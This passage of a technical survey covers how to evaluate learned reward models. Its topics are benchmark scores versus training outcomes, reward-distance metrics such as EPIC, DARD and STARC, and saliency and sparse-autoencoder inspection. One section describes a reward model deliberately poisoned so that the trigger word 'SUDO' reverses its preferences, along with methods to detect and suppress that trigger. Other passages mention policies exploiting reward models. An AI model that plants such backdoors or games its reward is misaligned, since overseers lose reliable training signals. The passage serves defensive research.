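| Tulu lineage, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with reversed labels in the training data | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

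In the top row, the nine reward models' benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but their training results span barely more than one. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced a policy that scored 59.8, and the one with the lowest produced a policy that scored 60.2. The correlation between benchmark score and training result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Adding the three deliberately bad reward models raises it to 0.88, so a high correlation can come entirely from a few models that nobody would have used.

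The similar results don't prove that the nine reward models are equally good. All of them matched a model trained directly on the same preference data, which scored 60.3, so the limit may lie in the data or the policy. PPO also included a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run over several settings, so a policy that improved to 60 and then learned to exploit its reward model would still be listed at 60.

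### Reward models from another lineage

The bottom row of the table is harder to explain. Its three reward models have the highest benchmark scores and are the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet the policies trained with them hardly improved. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the Llama base model, while the policy came from Tulu, which the Allen Institute for AI built separately on the same base. Sharing that base was apparently not enough to make the reward models effective for training the policy.

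These reward models can clearly rank the answers that the Tulu policy writes at the start, because the best-of-16 test used them to select among those answers. So the problem must arise from training. As the policy changes, it may begin to write answers that a reward model from another lineage misjudges. Or the policy may have barely changed, because a reward model can rank answers correctly while giving them nearly equal scores, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues showing that the spread of scores affects training. Because Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint, their results would look much the same whether the policy collapsed early or barely changed.

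The gap remained in repeat runs with a weaker penalty. Still, the finding comes from three reward models and one policy. Reward models of the right lineage also did worse when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO, so part of the effect may come from any mismatch between reward model training and PPO. The practical advice is to train one's own model with the method behind a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading that reward model.

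The effects of training are easier to see in mathematics, because a program can check the final answers. Yang and colleagues compared a standard reward model with InfoRM, a published method that tries to discard irrelevant information. The two were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from five unfamiliar sets of problems, at 83.0 and 82.5 per cent respectively. The policy answered 80.0 per cent of these problems correctly before PPO. After PPO, that share rose to 83.1 per cent with the standard reward model and fell to 49.9 per cent with InfoRM. On test problems like the training ones, InfoRM's score kept diverging from the share of correct answers as training went on.

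This resembles the robot case, with a similar held-out result and a far worse policy. But the researchers ran InfoRM as a baseline for their own method, and InfoRM's developers might have found settings that avoided the collapse.

### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

Generative reward models write out reasons for their verdicts, and both can be scored. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair in three benchmarks, given the correct label or, in one benchmark, comments from several human judges. Gemini then picked out the facts that decided the comparison, such as a calculation error, and checked whether the reward model's reasons mentioned them. The researchers counted a correct verdict as *spurious correctness* if the reasons missed those facts.

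Two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, gave about equally accurate verdicts. They scored 74.1 and 74.7 per cent respectively on one benchmark, 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2, and 65.2 and 65.1 on a third. The same 8-billion-parameter policy was then trained separately with each model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, but the results of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The models' reasoning had differed from the start, with unsound reasons behind 37 to 62 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20 to 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

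Across all the reward models used to train policies, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' results, depending on the benchmark. When a verdict counted only if its reasons were sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because there were only seven reward models and the result depends heavily on RRM-32B, which gave accurate verdicts but whose policy collapsed. Without RRM-32B, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.81 to 0.92 when the reasons are scored too. Scoring the reasons still helps, but verdicts alone correlate fairly well. Two of the remaining six models were also trained specifically to give reasons that match Gemini's, so they are not independent evidence.

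Another weakness is that Gemini both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. By this measure, Gemini had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of any model tested, at 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. This may be partly because its reasons were explained in the same way as the references it wrote. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's judgements with human annotators' and considered them reliable, but they accept that a pair can have more than one valid explanation.

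Training on verdicts can make the reasons worse. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on the first benchmark from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. The same training gave the smaller Qwen3-8B the 6.5-point gain on RewardBench 2 mentioned in section 3, yet the policy that learned from the trained Qwen3-8B did slightly worse than one that learned from the version without this training (57.6 against 58.1). The half-point difference could easily be chance, but the benchmark gain produced no visible benefit for the policy.

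### When a benchmark is worth running

Running a benchmark takes far less computation than a PPO run. RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and half an hour for a 70-billion-parameter one, on the kind of processor that its makers used for training. It would have identified all three of their deliberately bad reward models before anyone used them in a PPO run. Every reward model is also tested on the same questions, so two laboratories can compare results without sharing data. The score is a good guide to which reward model to use for choosing the best of several answers from an unchanged language model.

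Running several general benchmarks adds limited information because their scores are highly correlated. Across the 17 reward models in the PPO experiments, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other tests, and all of these tests overrated the reward models from the Llama lineage. A specialised test can add information, but it is difficult to show that it predicts results after training. Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.37 between scores on their benchmark and results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older sets. However, they compared only six reward models and used a very small policy, with half a billion parameters. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

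Popular benchmarks also become less informative as developers tune their models to them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less well for other groups' models than for models they had trained themselves, and they suspect some developers optimised for the old version.

New questions would fix that, but the most important limitation for training would remain: none of the wrong answers in these benchmarks comes from a policy trained against a reward model. The agent trajectories in section 2 have the same limitation. A reward model can rank every answer in the benchmark correctly and still give its highest score to a wrong answer that the benchmark doesn't contain.

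## Measuring the distance between a learned reward and a known one

A benchmark can test a reward model only on the answers in the benchmark. In a simulated task the true reward is a formula, so before training a policy, an engineer can compare it with the learned reward on any step an agent might take. Subtracting one reward from the other is the obvious way to compare them, but it can be badly misleading.

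### Why subtraction misleads

In the spoon example from section 4, the true reward is −|x|. A learned reward of −100|x| leads to the same behaviour because only the units have changed, yet the two rewards differ by 396 at x = −4. The rewards −0.001|x| and +0.001|x| never differ by more than 0.008 between −4 and 4, but the second sends the spoon away from the mouth. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies identically, or be almost equal and rank them in opposite orders.

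Potential shaping, described in section 1, causes the same trouble. A useful distance has to ignore scale and shaping but still detect differences that affect behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes one called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC removes the shaping from both rewards, correlates what is left, and then converts the correlation into a distance.

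### Removing the shaping

EPIC replaces the reward R for a step from state s to s′ by action a with a *canonical* reward:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. The first term inside the brackets is the average reward for jumping from s′ to a random state, the second is the average for jumping from s to a random state, and the third is the average for jumping between two random states.

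Suppose a cyclist moves between home, a bridge and the station, γ is 1, and any step that ends at the station earns 9. A step from any place to one of the three chosen at random then earns 3 on average. The step from home to the bridge earns 0, so its canonical reward is 0 + 3 − 3 − 3 = −3.

With shaping added, using a potential of 0 at home, 3 at the bridge and 6 at the station, the same step earns 3. The average for a jump from home rises to 6, while the averages for a jump from the bridge and for a jump between random places are still 3. The canonical reward is 3 + 3 − 6 − 3, which is −3 again. The shaping cancels because a potential changes the reward for one step out of a state and the average over all steps out of that state by the same amount.

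### From correlation to distance

The engineer next chooses a *coverage distribution*, a set of steps with a weight for each, and computes both canonical rewards on it. If ρ is the correlation between them, the EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so changing a reward's units doesn't change the distance.

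Another way to get the same number is to shift and rescale both canonical rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, subtract one from the other, and halve the root-mean-square difference. EPIC therefore does use subtraction, but only after removing the differences that don't matter. This form also explains why the distance obeys the *triangle inequality*, which says that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

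The spoon's reward depends only on the position it moves to, so the canonical form only subtracts the average reward, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The table compares the true reward −|x| with the learned reward x, weighting all positions equally.

| Positions covered | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −4 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| −4 to 4 | 0 | 0.71 |

Every row compares the same two rewards, and only the coverage differs. The distance also depends on the weights. If the position +1 gets 1 per cent of the weight instead of a sixth, the distance in the second row falls from 0.21 to 0.07. An engineer who takes the coverage from the recordings that trained the reward model will measure no difference between the two rewards.

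Correlating the returns of whole trajectories is simpler, but shaping can distort the result. Shaping adds an amount to the return that depends on where the trajectory starts, so varied starting points change the correlation. In a task where an agent moves along a line towards a target, Gleave and colleagues used this method to compare two rewards that differ only by shaping and got a distance of 0.56, while EPIC correctly gave less than 0.001. A rough version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, whereas training policies on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

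### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward, and D is the distance. The constant K depends on the coverage distribution. It must be large enough that, for every step, K times the step's weight in that distribution is at least the probability that the optimal policy for either reward makes that step at any given time.

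If one of the policies takes a certain step with probability 0.5 at some moment, and the coverage gives that step a weight of 0.001, K must be at least 500. If the coverage leaves the step out, no K is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. This happens with the spoon in the first row of the table, because the policy that is optimal for "x" soon leaves the covered positions.

Spreading the weight evenly over every conceivable step always gives a finite K, but it can be very large, as high as 40,000 in a world with 100 states and 4 actions. Leaving out steps that can't happen lowers K, so Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of the plausible ones. However, nobody knows before training a policy which steps it will take.

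Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and a distance of 0.01, it allows a regret of 160‖R‖, but an agent that earned ‖R‖ at every step forever would have a return of only 100‖R‖. The theorem shows that regret vanishes as the distance goes to 0, but experiments are needed to determine whether a distance of 0.05 is good enough.

The guarantee holds however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Testing a reward by training a policy can't offer this. Gleave and colleagues give two rewards for a small grid that have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a detour to avoid falling off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even though an agent trained without slipping would behave the same under both.

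### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts training results in PointMaze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on the true reward, one from synthetic preferences, and two from expert demonstrations with AIRL, the adversarial method from section 3. They wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to defeat the test.

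They measured each distance with coverage from a random policy, from an expert, and from runs that switch between the two. Then they trained policies from scratch on each reward, in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. They averaged the true returns over nine seeds.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
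|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The regression and preference rewards are close to the true one and train good policies, while the AIRL rewards are far from it and train bad ones. The order of the four learned rewards by distance is the same under all three kinds of coverage. The distance also tracked regret closely during reward model training.

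The distance separates good rewards from bad ones here, but it doesn't rank the good ones reliably. In the altered maze, the preference reward trained a better policy than the regression reward, although it is at least about twice as far from the true reward. The good rewards also had an advantage, because their training data was freshly sampled from the coverage distribution, with error-free labels and in practically unlimited amounts.

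The policies that AIRL trains alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The rewards were evidently adequate for the steps those policies took, but not for the steps of a new policy that is still learning. This failure is weak evidence against AIRL, because Fu and colleagues, who designed the maze, reported better results with AIRL, and Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation with mostly default settings.

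### The mirage

The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. An agent trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL reward. Yet with random or expert coverage, Mirage is closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards.

The expert has no reason to go near the spot, and a random policy seldom gets that far. The distance with random coverage, 0.017, therefore depends on a few chance visits and is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.035). Mixed coverage does better because the expert's actions carry the agent round the wall and the random ones then take it off the route. This raises the distance to 0.397, which correctly puts Mirage among the bad rewards.

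Poor coverage can also give a good reward a large distance. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward had a distance of 0.705, almost the value for uncorrelated rewards, compared with 0.558 for the worst AIRL reward and 0.00003 for Mirage.

Mixed coverage is a sensible default, but its success with Mirage depended on where the spot was. It could miss a misleading reward that is given only after a long sequence of deliberate wrong moves, like the eastward ride in section 2.

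### Distances for the misidentified robot rewards

Tien and colleagues generated their training data by mixing expert and random actions, which is close to the coverage that Gleave and colleagues recommend. They measured EPIC distances from the true reward twice, once on these data and once on the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Distance on its training data | Distance on states visited in training the agent |
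|---|---|---|
| Smaller network (128 and 64 units) | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network (three layers of 256) | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, clean labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, labels from the random teacher | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, full information | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Feeding, no information about the food | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network is slightly closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the training data, but much farther away on the states the agent visited. Its distance there is 0.707, the same as between two uncorrelated rewards. An engineer who measured the distance only on the training data would have picked the wrong network.

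Noisy labels produce a similar reversal. The reward model trained on them is closer to the truth on the training data but farther from it on the visited states. However, these differences are only about 0.03, and the figures are averages over three seeds. The reward models with clean labels and with full information both have a distance of 0.165 on the training data, but their distances on the visited states are 0.130 and 0.309. With that much variation between experiments, the reversal for noisy labels is weak evidence by itself.

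The reward model that can't see the food is an exception, because its distance is already very high on its own training data. Held-out comparisons test only whether the model's total rewards put whole trajectories in the right order, whereas EPIC compares the rewards step by step. A model could rank most runs correctly from the spoon's movement and still miss the steps where food is spilled or eaten. EPIC would detect this fault without any new states, so it is worth computing on the training data, even though a low distance there proves little.

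Measuring the distance on visited states is more informative, but collecting those states requires training an agent. This gives up the method's main practical advantage, which is that it needs no policy.

### Avoiding impossible steps

Another weakness of EPIC's first stage is that its averages include jumps between random states, many of which no agent can make, such as going from home straight to the station. A hand-written formula gives sensible rewards for these impossible jumps, but a neural network was never trained on them, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary.

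In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) wrote a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward for every possible step and is random noise for every impossible one. An agent never encounters the noise, and policies trained on this reward did as well as those trained on the true one. But in a version of the Reacher task, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.529.

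Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of how the environment responds to actions. It takes a random action in s and uses the model to predict the next state, instead of pairing s with a random state. It does the same from s′. The other stages are the same as in EPIC. One term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but they are at least close together.

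In Reacher with random coverage, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one learned by regression (0.182). Yet the policy trained on the preference reward had a return of only 32.8, compared with 82.3 for regression and 82.4 for the true reward. DARD ranked the two learned rewards correctly, at 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for regression, but that gap is small given the difference in returns, so nobody could have predicted the poor return from a DARD value alone.

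The model of the environment can be learned. In most cases, Wulfe and colleagues got nearly the same distances with a learned model as with the simulator. But DARD assumes the environment will respond in much the same way when the agent is in use, so it lacks EPIC's guarantee for changed environments.

DARD also works badly when all the steps the agent can take have nearly the same reward. If the reward depends only on the state reached, DARD's transformation reduces to the reward of that state minus the average reward of the states the agent could have reached instead. Suppose a robot moves a spoon by a millimetre per step and the reward is minus the distance in metres. The rewards of neighbouring states differ by at most a few thousandths. A reward model with errors of a hundredth may be accurate enough to guide the spoon across the room, but its DARD distance would reflect mainly those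 errors. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, where the true reward is smooth.

### What STARC proves

Shaping does not change EPIC or DARD distances, but S′-redistribution, the other freedom described in section 1, can. Adding that section's traffic-light reward to another reward does not change the ranking of policies, but EPIC still measures a difference between the original reward and the sum, because it compares rewards for individual steps.

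Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison), which remove both freedoms. One way to do this is to replace the reward with

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is now the state that action a leads to in the actual environment. V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, which can act at random. The terms in V are potential shaping that cancels any shaping in R. Averaging over S′ removes the redistribution. The method then divides each result by a measure of its size and computes the distance between the two resulting rewards.

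A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove an upper and a lower limit on the harm. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that is at least as good by the learned reward. The true return it loses is at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

where U is a constant for that environment. The lower limit has the same form with a smaller constant, and some switch that the learned reward approves always loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the worst case to be mild.

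EPIC has neither property. Its bound depends on ‖R‖, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return, so the bound may not limit the share of the achievable return that is at risk. EPIC can also give a positive distance for two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can set a lower limit on regret in every environment, since in some the agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids this objection because each distance applies to one environment. If the timing of the traffic lights changes, the engineer has to recalculate the distance.

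The theorems give constant factors but don't show that they are small, so the practical gain again has to be tested by experiment. Skalse and colleagues generated random worlds with 32 states and compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric built in the same way. The improvement is clear but moderate, and random rewards in tiny worlds may have little in common with the errors of a trained network.

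In larger tasks, STARC distances are hard to estimate. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The correct distance is 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The other rewards were still ranked in the expected order, with the reversed true reward farthest away at 1.7. The estimates can therefore rank reward models, but they can't show that any model is close enough to the true reward to use.

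Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing V takes nearly as much work as training a policy, which the direct comparison was supposed to avoid. They also point out that when rewards are known only for recorded steps, the averages used by EPIC and DARD can be far off because they cover so few of the conceivable steps. In a 10-by-10 grid, there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps between states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the canonical form to make it less sensitive to these gaps. They report that it was better at recognising which rewards came from the same agent.

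### Without a true reward

Each of these distances compares two rewards, but nobody has the true reward for a real robot or a language model. For benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a *proxy* reward on a large, expensive dataset and comparing cheaper reward models with it. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.10 of the proxy, then by the triangle inequality the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward. But somebody has to establish the 0.05 bound, and a proxy fitted to one-sided data may do very well on every available test. A new model with the same fault would be very close to the proxy, so the comparison would not reveal the fault.

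They also suggest comparing many reward models trained by different methods or on different data, and looking for clusters. A large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at a similar reward. This works only to the extent that the models' errors are independent, and models trained on the same one-sided data can share an error, like the ensemble in section 3.

Disagreement is more informative. If one network has learned −|x| from the spoon recordings and another has learned x, the distance between them is 0 on the recordings and 0.71 on positions from −4 to 4. The engineer can then tell, without knowing the true reward, that at least one of them is wrong behind the patient's head. A person can then judge a few pairs from that region to decide between them.

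A small distance between reward models can save work when people examine them by hand. Gleave and colleagues propose studying one model in a cluster closely and using the regret bound to extend some of the conclusions to the others. The coverage has to include the situations that matter, and someone still has to work out what the chosen model rewards.

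## Inspecting what the reward responds to

One way to find out what a reward model rewards is to change its input and see how the score changes. This requires neither the true reward nor a trained policy, so it works for language models as well as simulated robots. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adds that a reward may be easier to understand than the policy trained on it, because a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city may know the ride will end at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

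### Three ways to change the input

*Gradient saliency* measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. The calculation is much the same as the one used to adjust the network's weights in training (section 3), but it continues back to the input. In the spoon example from section 4, the learned reward x has a gradient of 1 everywhere. The true reward −|x| has a gradient of 1 in front of the mouth and −1 behind it, so measuring the gradient at one point behind the head would distinguish the two rewards.

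A gradient measures only how the score responds to tiny changes, and a tiny change to one pixel of a camera image seldom means anything. *Occlusion* instead hides or blurs a whole patch of the image and records how much the score changes. Repeating this for every patch produces a heat map. Heat maps made from either gradients or occlusion are called *saliency maps*.

A *counterfactual input* is an input that an engineer makes by hand to test a specific suspicion, and it can show a situation that would never occur naturally. Counterfactual inputs take longer to make than saliency maps, so Michaud and colleagues use the maps to form a hypothesis and counterfactuals to test it.

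### A reward for hiding the goal

In one of their tests, an agent moves around a small grid towards a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The reward network takes images from before and after each move as input. The researchers trained it directly on the true reward from an expert's runs, which is a more informative training signal than preference labels.

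The environment's own program finds the block in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. But the gradients were far larger for the second image than for the first, so the network was very unlikely to be using the same method. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 0 if a goal block was visible in the second image and 1 if none was. This shortcut is always right on the expert's runs, because the block disappears only when the agent is standing on it. They then tested the guess on three scenes that the game would never produce.

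| Altered scene | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | Negative |

All three results fit the guess, and the third shows that the network penalises visible blocks more when there are more of them.

This reward is clearly wrong, but it didn't always do harm. The researchers trained policies in a new version of the grid with a goal block in both corners. The learned reward there was about 0 on a block and slightly negative elsewhere. The policy trained on it still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because standing on a block scored higher than standing anywhere else. If the grid also contained an object that removed all the blocks, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, for a true return of 0.

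Saliency maps therefore have the same weakness as subtracting one reward from another (section 6). They show that the output changes, but not whether the change affects behaviour.

The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. Occlusion showed that the reward network depended most consistently on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network depended on the ball instead. As expected from the occlusion maps, removing the display made the Seaquest rewards much noisier and left the Breakout rewards unchanged. But a Seaquest policy trained on the noisier rewards scored 540, or 58 per cent of the score of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 41 per cent when the display was left in place.

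### Small gradients and large features

Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency to explain the robot failures described in section 4. They recorded a run of the policy trained on the learned reward, then computed the reward's gradient with respect to every input at each step. They also charted how much each input varied, because a gradient alone doesn't show how much an input contributes to the reward.

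If the gradient is roughly constant, an input's contribution is the gradient multiplied by the input's range. In the example from section 4, a gradient of only 0.01 on joint speed made spinning score higher than reaching for the target, because the speed could rise to 100. An engineer who sorted the inputs by gradient alone might ignore speed.

The Reacher map showed this pattern. The gradient on joint speed was positive but small, while the speeds varied greatly as the arm spun. The map revealed two other errors. The learned reward increased with the fingertip's signed offset from the target along one axis, and it rewarded torque at one of the two joints at nearly every step, although the true reward penalises torque at both.

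The labelled runs contained no such speeds, so multiplying the gradient by the range in the training data would have made the error look harmless. Tien and colleagues measured the range after training a policy, when the damage was already visible. An engineer who wanted to find such an error earlier would have to multiply each gradient by the largest value that an agent could reach, such as the top speed of the joint, because even a small weight can do harm if the agent can make the feature large.

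In Feeding, the sign of the gradient was more informative than its size. The gradient on the signed offset between spoon and mouth stayed positive and nearly constant throughout the run, but for a correct reward it would have turned negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth. In Itch Scratching, the gradients were large and positive on two components of the tool's offset from the itch and on the actions of the last two joints, which is consistent with the robot turning the end of its arm in circles.

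### Pairs of trajectories

A gradient describes one step at a time, so it can miss what a reward encourages over several steps. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show the user two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward of each. If a car gets an average reward of 4 when it drives straight and 2 when it swerves, the user may suspect that the reward penalises swerving.

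A search program chooses the pairs of trajectories. It favours pairs whose trajectories are similar but have very different rewards, and start at a moment when the choice of action matters. It also favours trajectories that are short, plausible for a trained agent and unlike those already shown.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a reward for a small world in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. They had learned the reward with AIRL, the adversarial method from section 3. Neural networks stood in for the human users who would learn from the explanations. Each network received 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features, then predicted the average reward of trajectories it had not seen.

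The correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions explained no more than about 36 per cent of the variation. Pairs from the best search were much more informative than random ones, but each took about 15 seconds to generate instead of 0.04. The researchers suggest several reasons for the remaining error, including too few pairs and a reward that often gave different scores to similar situations.

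These results don't show how much a person would learn. A neural network can use dozens of features at once, whereas people can follow only a few, as Wehner and colleagues acknowledge. People may also want different examples. The most informative searches gave similarity a weight of 0.98 out of 1, but *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), in a pilot study on ordinary prediction models rather than rewards, found that 20 crowd workers preferred the most similar explanation in only 63.81 per cent of cases. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) cites a survey in which only 21 per cent of 100 studies of counterfactual methods included tests with users. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactuals have helped people understand agents in controlled studies,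 but so far only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Splitting a language model's activity into features

For a text reward model, a gradient can show which words affect the score, but not which properties of those words matter. The *hidden state*, the long list of numbers that each layer of the network uses to represent the text, may contain this information. The hidden state is hard to read directly because each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

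A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of features. It has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, but only a few are active for any given text. One way to train it is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where h is the hidden state, ĥ is the version that the autoencoder rebuilds from its features, and zᵢ is the activity of feature i, which is never negative. The first term makes the features describe the hidden state accurately, and the second, with its strength λ, keeps most of them at 0. One feature might then be active mainly on apologies and another on numbered lists. Researchers usually name a feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common.

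*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model so that an engineer can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to safety, then tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean preference data.

### Detecting unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies cases in which a reward model prefers the right answer, then switches to the wrong one after a change that should make no difference. The researchers made three kinds of change:

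1. They used gradients to find the words that most affected the score and had GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, repeating this until the preference reversed.
2. They added a warning that the answer might be harmful or misleading to the better answer, and a sentence calling it helpful and safe to the worse one.
3. They added the word "SUDO" to the prompt for a reward model whose training data somebody had deliberately poisoned, so that this word would reverse its preferences.

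The second change is a less convincing test than the others, because a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it comes with a warning that it could be misleading.

To detect the changes, the researchers measured how much each autoencoder feature differed between the two answers and trained a small classifier on these differences. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the hidden states. They also tried suppressing the features whose activity had risen most after each change. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the poisoned reward model on a public set of harmlessness comparisons.

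| | Paraphrase | Added sentences | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes detected from hidden states (accuracy) | 51.4 | 73.6 | 54.3 |
| Changes detected from autoencoder features (accuracy) | 92.7 | 98.2 | 92.7 |
| Reversed preferences that suppression corrected | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Unaltered pairs still correct after suppression | 84.8 | 82.5 | 95.6 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy in the first two rows, so the paraphrases were almost undetectable from the hidden states but easy to detect from the features. Three other reward models, including two from the Skywork family, gave similar results on this dataset, with accuracies of 92.1 to 95.5 per cent from the features.

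Detection alone doesn't show that these features caused the reversals, because the classifier learned to separate altered pairs from unaltered ones and may have detected paraphrases partly by GPT-4o's style. Suppressing the features is a better test. This corrected nearly all the reversals due to the trigger word, which is strong evidence that the suppressed features carry its effect. It corrected only about a third of those due to paraphrasing, probably because that effect is spread over many more features.

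Suppression can also make a reward model less accurate. When the researchers used it against paraphrases in a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0 to 59.6 per cent. This may be because the suppressed features also have a legitimate use, or because the autoencoder loses information when it rebuilds the hidden state.

### Tracing inflated scores

Sometimes an engineer has a trained language model but not the reward model used to train it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from the change in the language model's behaviour. For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the trained model and four from the version before reinforcement learning. It then trains a new reward network to give the trained model's answer the highest score. With one earlier answer instead of four, the training loss would be the Bradley–Terry loss from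 section 3, with the trained model's answer always preferred.

The method was checked on five reward models that could be inspected. The rank correlation between the original and reconstructed scores was 0.81 to 0.89. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards also behaved much like those trained on the original rewards, winning 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons against them with GPT-4 as the judge.

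The next step is to divide each score among features. The last layer of the reward network computes the score as a weighted sum of the hidden state, and a sparse autoencoder expresses the hidden state as a sum of features. Apart from the autoencoder's error, the score is therefore

score = Σ ωᵢfᵢ + constant

where fᵢ is the activity of feature i and ωᵢ is the amount that each unit of activity adds to the score.

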